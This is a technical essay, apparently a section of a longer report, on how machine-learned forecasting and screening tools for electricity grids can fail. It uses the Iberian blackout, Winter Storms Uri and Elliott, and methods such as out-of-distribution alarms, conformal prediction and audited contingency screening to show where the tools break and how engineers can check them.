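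Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. A surplus of it pushes voltage up. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, while generators and shunt reactors (large coils at substations) can absorb it. Conventional plants in Spain did not always absorb as much as expected. Renewable plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output:

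reactive power absorbed = k × power produced

If k is 0.2, for example, a solar farm producing 100 MW absorbs 20 megavars of reactive power. If its output falls to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10, however high the voltage is. A fast drop in solar output can therefore raise the voltage. If the high voltage then causes other plants to disconnect, they stop absorbing reactive power too.

Voltages in Spain began to vary noticeably at 10:30. Around noon, the grid had two periods of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung back and forth. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure, which included connecting more lines and reducing exports to France. The oscillations died down, but these measures also raised the voltage. Operators had to disconnect some reactors during the oscillations because the voltage had temporarily fallen too low. By 12:32, according to Modern Power Systems'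 *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the voltage was below 420 kV and there was no notable oscillation. About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected.

At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Plants in Badajoz tripped at 12:33:16, and more across several provinces a second later. At 12:33:19, 22 seconds after the Granada trip, Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe. Operators switched the shunt reactors by hand, and Power Magazine notes that they did not have time to decide on and connect the remaining ones. Automatic load shedding started, but it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage further.

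The operators' readings showed little sign of an emergency even at the start of the cascade. Spain allows its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV on occasion. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports 417.9 kV on the grid side of the Granada transformer when its overvoltage protection tripped, and last readings of about 430 to 434 kV where the Badajoz plants connected, all within the Spanish limit. Many plants had protection settings that did not meet the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs, so plants could disconnect even when the grid voltage was within the limit.

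It is less clear whether operators should have seen the danger earlier. EPRI found that voltages at several places had risen into the emergency range during the morning and had reacted far too strongly to operators' actions, which it treats as a precursor of instability. The panel says the voltages were within the operating range after the oscillations. Some of this disagreement may come from Spain's unusually wide voltage limits; Portugal's upper limit is 420 kV. Gouverneur also reports that a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable the previous evening. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, replaced the unit overnight but decided after security assessments in the morning that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day.

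Red Eléctrica (2025) attributed the blackout to accumulated circumstances far beyond the N-1 criterion. The company had an interest in that conclusion, though the panel also found a combination of causes. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's judgement that ineffective voltage control was the key phenomenon, and that even much more inertia, the energy stored in spinning machines, would not have kept the grid synchronised.

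The panel had trouble establishing what happened because several Spanish distribution companies and generators were slow to supply good data, and some data did not arrive in time for the factual report. Digital Substation adds that there were too few phasor measurement units, which take precisely timed readings many times a second, for the panel to fully reconstruct the oscillations. The panel's recommendations include more of these units, automatic detection of oscillations and standard arrangements for sharing data after an event. ENTSO-E stresses in *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) that the recommended solutions are already technically available. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* counts 22 recommendations, including a common voltage range for the countries involved. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026)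 reports that the panel also wants automated voltage management that works faster than human operators.

### Which failures could recur with learned tools

Investigators write reports like these only after a disaster. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before August 2003 without causing a blackout, and nobody knows how often similar failures happen elsewhere without causing one. The three cases therefore show that such failures are possible and serious, but not how common they are.

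The silent failure at FirstEnergy is the easiest to imagine happening with a learned model. IT staff checked that their software was running and took that as proof that it was working. A utility could make the same mistake with a model whose server is up and whose numbers refresh every five minutes, even if the numbers are wrong. Triggering a test alarm and asking the control room whether it appeared would have exposed the failed alarm program. A load forecast gets a similar test whenever the actual load comes in. But most of the failures that a learned screen for dangerous failures ranks low will never happen, so someone would have to run the full physics calculation on a sample of them to check the ranking.

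Stale data would affect both learned and conventional software, but the repair could be different. Once MISO's staff knew that the Stuart–Atlanta line was out, they changed one entry and the state estimator found a solution. If a learned model has learned an old network layout from its training data, there may be no entry to change. Developers might have to retrain and retest the model, which would probably take it out of use for much longer than an afternoon.

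The 2011 case shows how records of past events can mislead. The Arizona line had tripped several times before without starting a cascade, most recently two months earlier. A screening model trained on the region's past outages would probably have ranked the loss of this line as fairly harmless. On 8 September it was dangerous, in part because power plants around San Diego and in Baja California were producing about 1,600 MW less than at the summer peak, so the area depended more on imports. Spain's records would have been even less useful for training because they contained no earlier blackout of this kind. Extreme cold, as in Winter Storms Uri and Elliott, is a more familiar cause of grid conditions that past records don't cover.

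Physics-based software also failed in 2011 because engineers had left important equipment out of its models. But where the network data were right, as at Imperial, the software predicted an overload without needing an earlier example of one.

Backup tools need to differ enough from the tools they replace that the same fault is unlikely to disable both. FirstEnergy's second server was no help because it received the same stalled program. A second copy of a learned model would be no better, and a fallback that engineers fitted to the same records might fail on the same day. MISO's software was a more independent check on FirstEnergy's, and both were out of action at once only through bad luck. If a utility and its reliability coordinator bought the same model from the same vendor, both could get wrong answers on the same unusual day.

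Independent information also does little good if nobody has to resolve conflicts between it and the operators' own tools. FirstEnergy's operators had good evidence from AEP an hour and a half before the cascade, but they set it aside because their own screens showed no alarms. The same could happen when a field crew's report contradicts a learned tool. A procedure could require the operator to check the raw measurements or phone the neighbouring control room before dismissing either the report or the tool's output.

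### Where the comparison breaks down

A crashed alarm system gives no output, while a learned model outside its validated range still gives plausible output. At FirstEnergy, calls from outside eventually made operators suspicious of the missing alarms, and one operator noticed that nothing was updating. A bad forecast arrives on time, in the usual format and with a believable number, so operators would have less reason to suspect it until the actual load diverged from it. If nobody routinely compares a tool's output with events, an error could last far longer than the 88 minutes at FirstEnergy.

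Two lesser-known failures are closer precedents for learned models than the famous alarm crash, because in both, conventional software gave wrong answers that looked normal. MISO's monitoring tool produced obsolete results after 15:05 because its model was missing a line trip. The operating limits used in 2011 were invalid because the model left out the effect of protection schemes. Investigators could trace each of these errors to a specific omission, but a learned model's error may not have a single omission behind it.

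MISO's state estimator failed in a more useful way, because the wrong line status left a mismatch too large for the software to accept. Staff lost a tool for hours, but once they looked, they knew they had no valid answer. A learned model will normally return a number for any input in the right format unless its developers add a similar check.

The Spanish blackout also shows the limits of human checks. In Ohio, an operator with accurate information would have had about an hour to act after the first major line tripped. In Spain, nobody could have reviewed a recommendation and switched equipment within 22 seconds, so requiring a person's approval would not have protected the grid at that stage. The panel's preference for faster automatic voltage control is reasonable, but it doesn't favor learned control in particular, because a conventional automatic reactor switch could provide that speed.

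Learned tools might have helped in some of these events. FirstEnergy had valid measurements all afternoon, and a separate anomaly detector could have flagged the missing lines, although a simple written rule that compared breaker positions every minute would have done so too. At Imperial, a tool that ranked warnings well might have alerted an operator to the transformer problem 44 minutes early. A learned warning of voltage instability in Spain would have been the hardest to build, because it needed detailed records of oscillations and plant behaviour that even the investigators struggled to obtain.

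## How do learned models fail in extreme weather?

Winter Storm Uri hit Texas and the south-central United States in February 2021, and Winter Storm Elliott crossed the eastern half of the country in December 2022. In both storms, demand rose while power plants failed, and operators had to cut customers off. FERC and NERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) reports that operators shed more than 23,400 MW of load during Uri, the largest controlled load shed in US history. During Elliott they shed 5,400 MW, the largest on record for the Eastern Interconnection, according to FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). Elliott is a useful test of how fitted models behave in weather they have no examples of, because most of the grid operators that FERC and NERC examined after the storm forecast demand with models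 that drew on only about three years of records.

### Three ways for conditions to change

Let x stand for a model's inputs, such as temperature, hour and type of day, and y for demand. The joint distribution of the two splits into two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how often each combination of inputs occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each level of demand is given those inputs. Developers fit a model by minimizing its average error on past records. A low error on those records is evidence of a low error on new data only if the new data come from the same distribution, and either P(x) or P(y | x) can change.

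Suppose first that P(x) changes, so the model receives inputs that are rare or absent in its records. For example, a hypothetical utility has no records below 20°F. Its demand is 20,000 MW at 65°F and rises by 200 MW for each degree below that, reaching 29,000 MW at 20°F. Below 20°F, each further degree adds 350 MW, so demand at 0°F is 36,000 MW. A straight line fitted to the records gives 33,000 MW at 0°F, which is 3,000 MW too low.

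A decision tree does worse because it sorts inputs into bins and predicts the average of the past cases in each bin. 0°F falls in the same bin as the coldest days on record, so its prediction stays near 29,000 MW. Both models may fit the records almost perfectly.

ERCOT's battery forecast probably shares this weakness, because six of the seven models it averages are decision trees or are usually built from them. The neural network that ERCOT adds for some extreme weather can extend a trend beyond its training data, but that trend may be wrong.

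In the second kind of shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same inputs lead to different demand. Heat pumps are an example. They move heat indoors from the outside air, which gets harder as the air gets colder. In severe cold, homes with heat pumps fall back on resistance heating, which turns electricity directly into heat. FERC and NERC report that such a home can draw up to four times as much power at −10°F as at 32°F.

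If households already had the heat pumps and the records contain no such cold, this is the straight-line problem again. But if households installed them after the records ended, they now use more power on a 0°F morning, and even a model with plenty of examples of that temperature will underestimate demand. *Feb. 2021 Electricity Blackouts and Natural Gas Shortages in Texas*, a report from two US national laboratories, puts the share of Texas homes with electric heat pumps at over 60% and names home heating as the driver of the rise in demand during Uri.

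Wind forecasts have a similar weakness. A turbine normally produces more as the wind picks up, but very high wind, extreme cold or ice on the blades can shut it down. Blade icing was among the most common freezing problems in Uri. If a model's inputs don't include ice, the same wind speed can correspond to two very different outputs. In Elliott, wind output in the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central plains, fell from 17,900 MW on 22 December to 2,700 MW on the evening of the 24th. Operators there had to guess how long the strong wind would last and how many wind farms would shut down.

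When models that predict line flows fail in extreme weather, the cause is often a change in the network itself. Suppose three identical lines carry 1,500 MW into a city, and all three were in service in every training record. A learned model will predict a third of the total, 500 MW, on each line. If ice brings one line down, the other two will carry 750 MW each, 50% more than the model predicts. A power flow calculation gives 750 MW as soon as someone enters the outage.

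Adding each line's status as an input does not fix this by itself. Because the status never varied in the records, any effect the model assigns to an outage fits them equally well. Developers need examples of outages, and they can generate as many as they have time to compute because the circuit equations still hold when lines are out. This gives them an advantage over load forecasters. *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) lists this large supply of simulated data among the reasons machine learning has become practical for grids. Even so, a bad ice storm can take out a combination of lines that nobody simulated, at a demand level nobody simulated.

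### Why a good average can hide a bad day

Buyers and regulators usually see a forecasting model's average error, which weights each kind of day by how often it occurs:

average error = sum over all x of P(x) × error at x

If a model's error is 8% on one day of the year and 1.98% on each of the other 364, its average error for the year is 2.0%. Without the bad day, the average would be 1.98%, a difference too small to notice in an annual report.

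The same arithmetic affects training. In three years of daily peaks, the coldest day is less than a thousandth of the data, so a developer can lower the average error more by slightly improving forecasts for ordinary days than by getting that day right. Developers can give rare days extra weight, but only if the training data includes some.

PJM aims to keep the error of its daily peak forecast within 3%. Between 1 and 23 December 2022, the error exceeded 3% on only one day. On the 23rd, the first day of the emergency, the forecast was 6.6% too low. The tool was very good for most purposes, and its hit rate that month would have looked very good despite the large error in the emergency.

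Learned models can fail in extreme weather because they have few examples of it to learn from. ERCOT argues that traditional approaches rely on linear models, which miss complicated patterns in demand. Neural networks, which researchers were already trying on load forecasting in 1990, can represent a bend in the demand curve that a straight line misses, but they need data on both sides of the bend. Chen and colleagues point out that deep networks also tend to overfit, meaning that they fit the quirks of their training data and then do badly on new data. They mention a standard technique that reduces overfitting, particularly when data are scarce, as they always are for extremes.

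FERC and NERC investigated what went wrong with the forecasts that grid operators used. Their findings are good evidence about models fitted to short histories. But the agencies did not run competing models on the same days, so the findings can't show whether a modern neural network would have done better or worse than a simple regression.

### What the forecasts missed in Uri and Elliott

The errors below are percentages of the actual peak. The Uri figures come from NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, and PJM's come from its *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). The Duke Energy Carolinas figure comes from ScottMadden, a consultancy. The last two rows are FERC and NERC's averages for eight balancing authorities. They combine forecasts made one to four days ahead and count the size of each error, regardless of whether the forecast was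 too high or too low.

| Day of the peak | Balancing authority | Forecast made | Error | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uri, 15 February 2021 | ERCOT | Five days ahead | 8.95% low | about 6,900 MW |
| | ERCOT | Day ahead | 0.05% low | about 40 MW |
| | MISO, southern area | Five days ahead | 17.87% low | about 5,500 MW |
| | MISO, southern area | Day ahead | 1.17% low | about 360 MW |
| | SPP | Five days ahead | about 4% low | – |
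| | SPP | Day ahead | 2.99% high | none |
| Elliott, 23 December 2022 | PJM | Before the day | 6.6% low | 9,042 MW |
| Elliott, 24 December 2022 | PJM | Before the day | 7.2% low | 9,390 MW |
| Elliott | Duke Energy Carolinas | – | about 10% low | – |
| Elliott, 23 December 2022 | Average of eight | One to four days ahead | 11.25% | – |
| Elliott, 24 December 2022 | Average of eight | One to four days ahead | 8.51% | – |

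The Elliott errors were not random scatter. Of the 64 forecasts behind the averages, only eight were too high.

A load forecast can go wrong because the weather forecast was wrong or because the load model was. Writing f for the load model, the error splits in two:

demand − f(forecast weather) = [demand − f(actual weather)] + [f(actual weather) − f(forecast weather)]

The second bracket is the part of the error due to the weather forecast, and it should shrink as the day gets closer. During Uri, MISO's load forecast for its southern area went from nearly 18% low to about 1% low in four days, which suggests that most of the error came from the weather forecast. Texas had some of the same difficulty during Elliott. ERCOT's *December 2022 Cold Weather Operations Public Report* (2023) describes weather forecasts that changed a lot from one run to the next and got the timing and strength of the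 cold front wrong, and the load forecasts changed with them. If a learned weather model supplied the temperatures, any errors it made in unprecedented weather would also be part of the second bracket.

Further east, the load models themselves were also a serious source of error. After Winter Storm Elliott, some of the eight authorities reran their models with corrected temperatures, a check called a backcast. FERC and NERC found that the results were still off, so even a perfect weather forecast would not have made the load forecasts accurate.

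ERCOT's day-ahead forecast for Uri was clearly good, but its error of 0.05%, or about 40 MW, can't be confirmed. ERCOT was cutting off customers for most of 15 February, up to 20,000 MW of load by evening, so nobody could measure what demand would have been. The "actual" peak of 76,819 MW is an estimate, and it is probably uncertain by far more than 40 MW.

#### Why Elliott was so hard to forecast

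PJM had trained its load models on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, and the cold on 23 December was outside that range. One of the eight authorities had temperatures three standard deviations below its normal December lows. The speed of the temperature drop, from 49°F to 7°F in Chattanooga, also mattered. Heaters normally switch on and off, so only some are running at any moment, but after a drop like that they run constantly.

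Christmas Eve in 2022 also fell on a Saturday for the first time since 2016, and most of the authorities assumed that the holiday would lower demand, as it usually does. PJM's holiday forecasts had more often been too high than too low, and in recent years its forecasters had adjusted their process to correct for this. In 2022 that correction may well have pushed the forecast in the wrong direction.

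The demand itself was not extreme. PJM's peak of 136,010 MW was not among its ten highest winter peaks, and planners had projected almost exactly that peak for a normal winter. But the models had no example of that much demand on that date, after that kind of temperature drop. Checking whether the forecast was plausible for winter would not have revealed a problem.

#### How much of this was machine learning?

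PJM described its forecast as the output of an algorithm trained on past data, which makes it a learned model, but did not specify whether the algorithm was a neural network or something simpler. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which serves Tennessee and parts of neighbouring states, used 24 hourly regression models for its seasonal assessment. These were also fitted to data and can fail for the same reasons, though most people would call them statistics rather than AI. The Uri figures are for the forecasts as issued and don't separate a model's output from any changes staff made to it.

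A longer training history includes more extreme days, but it also includes homes and factories that no longer resemble today's. TVA fitted its models to the previous three years, then ran them on every hour of weather since 1960 to estimate how current customers would respond to a wide range of temperatures. But if those three winters were mild, the models still have to extrapolate to severe cold. They also assumed that the worst winter weather comes in January, and Winter Storm Elliott arrived before Christmas.

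Staff at some authorities adjusted their forecasts by hand. Louisville Gas and Electric/Kentucky Utilities and the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper used an "adder", an extra amount on top of the forecast to allow for error, and they had the smallest errors of the eight for 24 December. This evidence comes from only two companies in one storm, and an adder was bound to look good when nearly every forecast was low. On an ordinary day, it would mean paying for plants that nobody needs. Still, it's a fair argument against sending forecasts to scheduling software without letting anyone change them. Both companies had to shed load during the storm anyway, because supply was also a problem.

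### The same cold breaks the power plants

Grid operators keep reserves on the reasonable assumption that several bad things rarely happen together. The chance of a large forecast miss (A) and mass plant failures (B) on the same day is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Suppose two events each happen on one day in 1,000. They would coincide about once in 2,700 years if they were independent, but could coincide about every three years if the same cold causes both. Winter Storm Elliott was the fifth cold spell in 11 years in which plant failures put the grid at risk.

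At the worst point of Elliott, failures had taken out 90,500 MW of generation. FERC and NERC's *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023) attributes 31% of the failures to freezing and 24% to fuel problems. Owners blamed another 41% on mechanical or electrical faults, but investigators found that these faults also became more common as the temperature fell. Gas wells froze just as households needed more gas for heating, and production in the Utica shale, one of the two main gas formations in Appalachia, dropped by 54%.

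Nearly 80% of the freezing failures happened at temperatures above the minimum the plant's owner had documented. A documented limit is of little use if nobody has tested it under realistic conditions, and the same will be true of a learned model's validated range.

PJM went into 23 December with about 158,000 MW of operating capacity against a forecast peak of 127,000 MW. It had allowed for outages based on the average from past cold spells, and recent history suggested that an extra 5% to 10% of plants might fail. By the next morning, about 47,000 MW, or 24% of the fleet, was on forced outage. For 92% of the outages, PJM had less than an hour's notice or heard only afterwards. The simple average of past outages failed in the same storm as the sophisticated load forecast. PJM avoided load shedding but called the risk "very real".

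These invented numbers show how the errors add up. A system's learned load forecast has an average error of 2%, but on a cold day it predicts a peak of 92 GW and the actual peak is 100 GW, an error of 8%. Staff have committed 103 GW of plants: 92 GW for the forecast peak, 6 GW of reserve and 5 GW to cover expected breakdowns.

| Step | Change | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Plants committed, minus actual demand | 103 − 100 GW | +3 GW |
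| Expected breakdowns | −5 GW | −2 GW |
| Further breakdowns from the cold | −10 GW | −12 GW |
| Fast-starting plants | +5 GW | −7 GW |
| Customers paid to cut demand: 4 GW promised, 1 GW delivered | +1 GW | −6 GW |
| Imports from neighbours in the same storm | 0 | −6 GW |

Operators have to disconnect 6 GW of customers, and more if they want any reserve for the next failure. The blackouts resulted from the combination of the 8% forecast error and more breakdowns than expected. With the usual 2% error, staff would have committed 6 GW more generation, and the system would have just met demand, with no reserve. With the 8% error but only the expected breakdowns, it would have had 4 GW to spare.

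The situations in the last two rows are realistic. On the evening of 23 December, PJM asked for 4,336 MW of paid demand reductions and got about 1,100 MW. Early on 24 December, six balancing authorities were simultaneously at the highest emergency level, which means load shedding is imminent or under way, so they had little power to spare for each other.

Better load forecasts can't prevent every grid failure in extreme weather, and they would have made little difference during Winter Storm Uri. ERCOT knew the day before roughly how much power Texas would need. But over the two worst days, it had an average of 34,000 MW of plants out of service, nearly half of its all-time winter peak demand, and its connections to other grids could bring in only 1,220 MW.

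After Winter Storm Elliott, FERC and NERC concluded that operators should prepare several days ahead for a wider range of outcomes, covering demand, plant failures, fuel and simultaneous problems on several neighbouring grids. A learned forecast is therefore more useful if it gives a range instead of a single number. The forecasts also have to show how likely different outcomes are to occur together. Even if one tool gives a sensible range for demand and another gives a sensible range for outages, staff who treat the two as independent will badly underestimate the chance of high demand and widespread outages at the same time.

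### What a model can learn from a storm

Adding data from winter storms Uri and Elliott to the training set helps, but some of the data can be misleading. For example, ERCOT's meters recorded low demand during Uri because so many customers had no power. A model trained on those raw readings would predict that demand falls in extreme cold. Developers have to replace the readings with an estimate of what customers would have used, and that estimate also comes from a model.

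Outage forecasting, which ERCOT lists among its possible uses of machine learning, may be a better use of storm records. A single storm can provide thousands of examples. Generating units had 4,124 outages, reductions in output or failed starts in Uri and 3,565 in Elliott. These examples are not all independent, though, because units in the same region went through the same cold and often depended on the same gas supply.

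Plants also change after a disaster. FERC has since approved stricter cold-weather standards, and many owners have improved their preparations. Utility Dive reports that grid operators avoided load shedding in two cold snaps in January 2024, and that plants had fewer outages than in other winter storms, possibly because owners were better prepared. A model trained only on Uri and Elliott might now predict too many failures. That is safer than predicting too few, but operators may start to ignore a tool that keeps raising false alarms.

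The operators' own decisions also caused some of what happened in Uri. Most of the gas production and processing sites that investigators surveyed were not on the lists of critical customers that utilities protect from load shedding. When ERCOT ordered load shedding, some of these sites lost power, which reduced the supply of gas to power plants. Investigators couldn't work out how much of the lost production load shedding caused, because the storm was also bringing down power lines. A model trained on cold spells without load shedding would have no examples of this effect, and one trained on Uri would have a single example in which the effect is mixed with that of the downed lines.

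## Can a tool tell when it should not be trusted?

A simple alarm for unfamiliar weather would probably have gone off at PJM on 23 December 2022, because the cold that day was outside the range of the load model's training data. The alarm would have given staff a reason to keep more plants ready, although it would not have shown that the forecast was too low, let alone by 9,000 MW.

Engineers can also put an error range around a model's output, check its recommendations with physics-based software, prove limits on what it can output, or run it beside an older tool. But each method depends on an assumption, and a storm that makes the model wrong can also make that assumption false.

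### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection measures how unlike the training data a new input is. For a single input such as temperature, a simple score is:

distance = |value now − average in the training data| ÷ standard deviation

If December mornings in the records average 35°F with a standard deviation of 10°F, a 5°F morning scores 3. With many inputs, the score also has to reflect which values normally occur together. Saturdays and Christmas Eves are both ordinary, but PJM's training data contained no Christmas Eve that fell on a Saturday. Density scores estimate how common the whole combination was in the records.

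An engineer then picks a threshold, and the software raises an alarm for any score above it. Suppose a year of daily forecasts includes five days of truly unfamiliar weather:

| Threshold | Unfamiliar days flagged | Ordinary days flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 of 5 | 36 of 360 | 12% |
| Medium | 4 of 5 | 11 of 360 | 27% |
| High | 3 of 5 | 4 of 360 | 43% |

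The right alarm threshold depends on the consequences of false alarms and misses. For a load forecast, a false alarm may mean paying for extra reserve, while a miss may lead to load shedding. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) addresses the same problem in learned fault detectors, where false trips and missed trips have different consequences that ordinary accuracy scores don't show. It first sets a limit on false trips, then chooses a threshold that stays within it. A utility could set a similar limit on false alarms about unfamiliar weather.

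A distance score depends only on the inputs. If households have installed heat pumps since the records ended, a 25°F morning will still resemble past ones and won't trigger the alarm, even though demand at that temperature has changed. The alarm also won't be triggered if the weather forecast wrongly gives an ordinary temperature for an unusually hot or cold day.

A stricter approach is to give no answer without a close precedent. *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* (Cerar, Sodin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that estimates how long a short circuit can last before generators fall out of step. The tool looks up past grid states with exactly the same lines in service, and abstains if there are none. On a synthetic grid with 39 buses (points where lines, plants or loads connect), it answered more than 99.99% of cases. On seven months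 of data from ELES, Slovenia's transmission operator, it answered 73%, and only 56% when it was limited to earlier records.

The Slovenian grid had 1,785 different line configurations in those seven months, and 1,049 of them appeared only once. Most of the others appeared and disappeared within hours. When Cerar and colleagues froze the library at a cutoff date, at most 2.84% of later grid states had a match in it. Anyone who had tested the tool only on the synthetic grid would have expected it to answer almost every time. The researchers' matching rule treats nearly identical configurations as different, so a looser rule would let the tool answer more often, at some risk of using a misleading precedent.

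Abstaining also creates work, because someone has to run the full simulation instead. At the strictest safety threshold, the tool caught 97.5% of the unsafe Slovenian states but referred 81% of all states for simulation. Much of that was unavoidable, since 62% of the states were unsafe at that threshold. The tool avoided about half the simulations a perfect screen could have avoided. Cerar and colleagues also tested several measures of how well past cases supported an answer. No single measure was the best guide to the actual error on both grids, so a tool can show the past cases behind an answer without giving a reliable confidence score.

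### Error ranges and what they guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a single forecast into a range with a stated chance of containing the true value. It works with any model because it uses only the model's past errors. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, set out the general procedure, which for a load forecast could go like this:

1. Set aside 999 past days that developers did not use to train the model.
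2. Run the model on those days and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors. For 90% coverage, take the 900th smallest, which might be 1,500 MW.
4. Publish each new forecast as a range that extends 1,500 MW either side of the model's output.

The guarantee comes from counting. Add tomorrow's error to the 999 old ones. If the days are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 errors is equally likely, tomorrow's error has the same chance of taking each place in the sorted list. So:

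P(demand falls within the range) = 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90%

This holds even if the model is bad, because a bad model gets a wide range. But it requires the days to be exchangeable, and a storm day is not exchangeable with the others because its error is far more likely to be among the largest. A 90% range fitted to PJM's peak forecasts for 1 to 22 December 2022 would have extended no more than 3% either side of the forecast, so the 6.6% error on the 23rd would have been well outside it.

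The 90% is also an average over all forecasts. Somers (2026), in *The Cost of Coverage*, applied conformal prediction to six forecasting methods at two British wind farms of 12.3 MW and 28.7 MW. At the smaller farm, this raised the share of actual outputs that fell within one method's day-ahead ranges from 83% to the intended 90%. But several methods' ranges still contained the actual output less often than intended in high winds and more often than intended in light winds.

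Calibrating separately for light, medium and high forecast winds largely fixed this. Coverage in forecast high winds rose to between 87% and 92%, and the ranges became slightly narrower on average. The remaining problem came from errors in the weather forecast. In 16% of the periods that turned out to have high winds, the forecast had predicted medium winds, and in those periods coverage fell to about 55% whichever way Somers calibrated the ranges.

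Most of the energy missed in high winds was above the range, so the farms produced more than expected, which is the safer error in a shortage. However, Somers excluded data from stopped and curtailed turbines, so the test does not cover shutdowns caused by ice or extreme wind. Failing to predict those shutdowns is the error that matters most in a winter storm.

#### Ranges that adapt

Adaptive versions widen the range after a miss and narrow it a little after each success. Gibbs and Candès do this by adjusting the miss rate that the procedure aims for, here called a:

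new a = a + g × (0.10 − miss)

"Miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it didn't, and g is a step size, which they set at 0.005. Each miss lowers a by 0.0045. Starting from 0.10, it takes 23 misses in a row to bring a below zero, at which point the range becomes infinitely wide and is useless to an operator. With hourly forecasts, that is almost a day. Until then, the range can't extend further than the largest error in the calibration data.

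Gibbs and Candès prove that, over T forecasts, the share of misses differs from 10% by at most:

(0.9 + 0.005) ÷ (0.005 × T) = 181 ÷ T

This bound is about 2 percentage points for a year of hourly forecasts, which is impressive given that it assumes nothing about the weather. For a 72-hour storm, it rises to 251 percentage points, so the range could miss in every hour without breaking the guarantee. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over the stream of data.

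A larger step makes the method react faster but less steadily. At the smaller British farm, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 widened one method's day-ahead range from 45% to 71% of the farm's capacity, with the same average coverage. Feedback also arrives late, because nobody knows whether a day-ahead forecast was right until a day later. Somers picked the best adaptive rule for each case in hindsight. On a score that combines width and misses, it beat ordinary calibration by 3.5% at 30 minutes ahead but did 1% worse at 24 hours. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes most existing methods as slow to adapt and proposes a quicker one.

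Recalibration seems to work for lasting changes. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) cites a study in which forecast ranges that had covered only 52% to 72% of electricity prices reached the intended 90% after rolling recalibration. An adaptive range is probably useful for new customers, new wind farms or a warmer decade, but it will adjust too late for most storms.

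### What a physics check can and can't catch

Software can run a recommended action through a full power flow and repeat the contingency analysis on the resulting grid before the operator sees the recommendation. Suppose a learned tool suggests moving a line to another busbar to relieve an overload. The power flow shows that the move would relieve it, but the contingency analysis shows that losing a nearby transformer would then push a third line to 112% of its emergency rating. The software therefore withholds the suggestion from the operator.

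The check can't reveal a better option that the tool never proposed, such as a free switching action instead of expensive redispatch. A utility can look for missed options by running a slower conventional search on a sample of past problems.

An omission is more dangerous when a learned screener decides which contingencies the physics software analyzes. For example, a grid might have 5,000 possible contingencies, 20 of them dangerous. The screener might pass 250 contingencies to the physics software, including 99% of the dangerous ones on ordinary days and 90% in a storm.

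| | Ordinary day | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous contingencies | 20 | 20 |
| Passed on for study, on average | 19.8 | 18 |
| Dropped, on average | 0.2 | 2 |
| Chance of dropping at least one | 18% | 88% |

The last row is calculated as 1 − 0.99²⁰ and 1 − 0.90²⁰, which assumes that the misses are independent. In practice, misses would probably cluster because contingencies in the same part of the grid resemble each other, so the screener would miss none in some runs and several in others. A real storm would also usually make more than 20 contingencies dangerous.

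Every result on the operator's screen during the storm is correct because the physics software calculated it, but two dangerous contingencies are missing. If the software then checks a recommended action against the same 250 contingencies, the action could pass even if it makes one of the missing two worse. The usual accuracy figure would not reveal the problem either, because a screener that called all 5,000 contingencies safe would be right 99.6% of the time.

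Published detection rates are close to the invented ones. *Admittance Sensitivity-Informed Modular GP for Scalable Topology-Adaptive Power-Flow Learning* (2026) reports that its model found 98% of voltage violations on test grids of 57, 118 and 300 buses, even with three simultaneous outages. If the same rate applied to the 20 dangerous contingencies, the model would miss an average of 0.4 per run.

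#### Checking what the screener dropped

The surest remedy is to run a physics-based check on every credible contingency, including those the learned model screened out. In *Severity-Aware Minimum Security Sets for Accelerated Preventive SCOPF Using Machine Learning*, Alizadeh, Zeynali and colleagues (2026) use a learned screener to shrink the hard optimisation problem of finding the cheapest way to run power plants so that the grid survives any single outage. After solving the smaller problem, they check the solution against the full list of contingencies, so a screener's mistake should show up before anyone acts on the result. They tested this on grids of 60 and 118 buses and deliberately allowed small violations in exchange for speed.

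This arrangement speeds up the optimisation but not the final check. Where even the check is too slow, software can run it on a random sample of the skipped contingencies. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) tested such an audit on three public grid models of up to 1,354 buses. The screener was a fast linear approximation of the circuit equations, similar to the formula for lines A and B, so the results are also a warning about conventional screening.

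Manoharan first set the screener's threshold on past data to allow no more than 15% of skipped contingencies to cause an overload. Under heavier loading, 50% to 86% of them did on two of the three grids. Adjusting the threshold during operation didn't solve the problem, because the screener was giving dangerous contingencies the same scores as harmless ones. The audit kept all three grids within the 15% limit and saved 29% to 75% of the full power flows. In each run, full power flows on the random sample show how often the skipped contingencies cause overloads, and the software then skips only as many as the sample supports. The guarantee still holds in a storm because the sample is taken during the storm.

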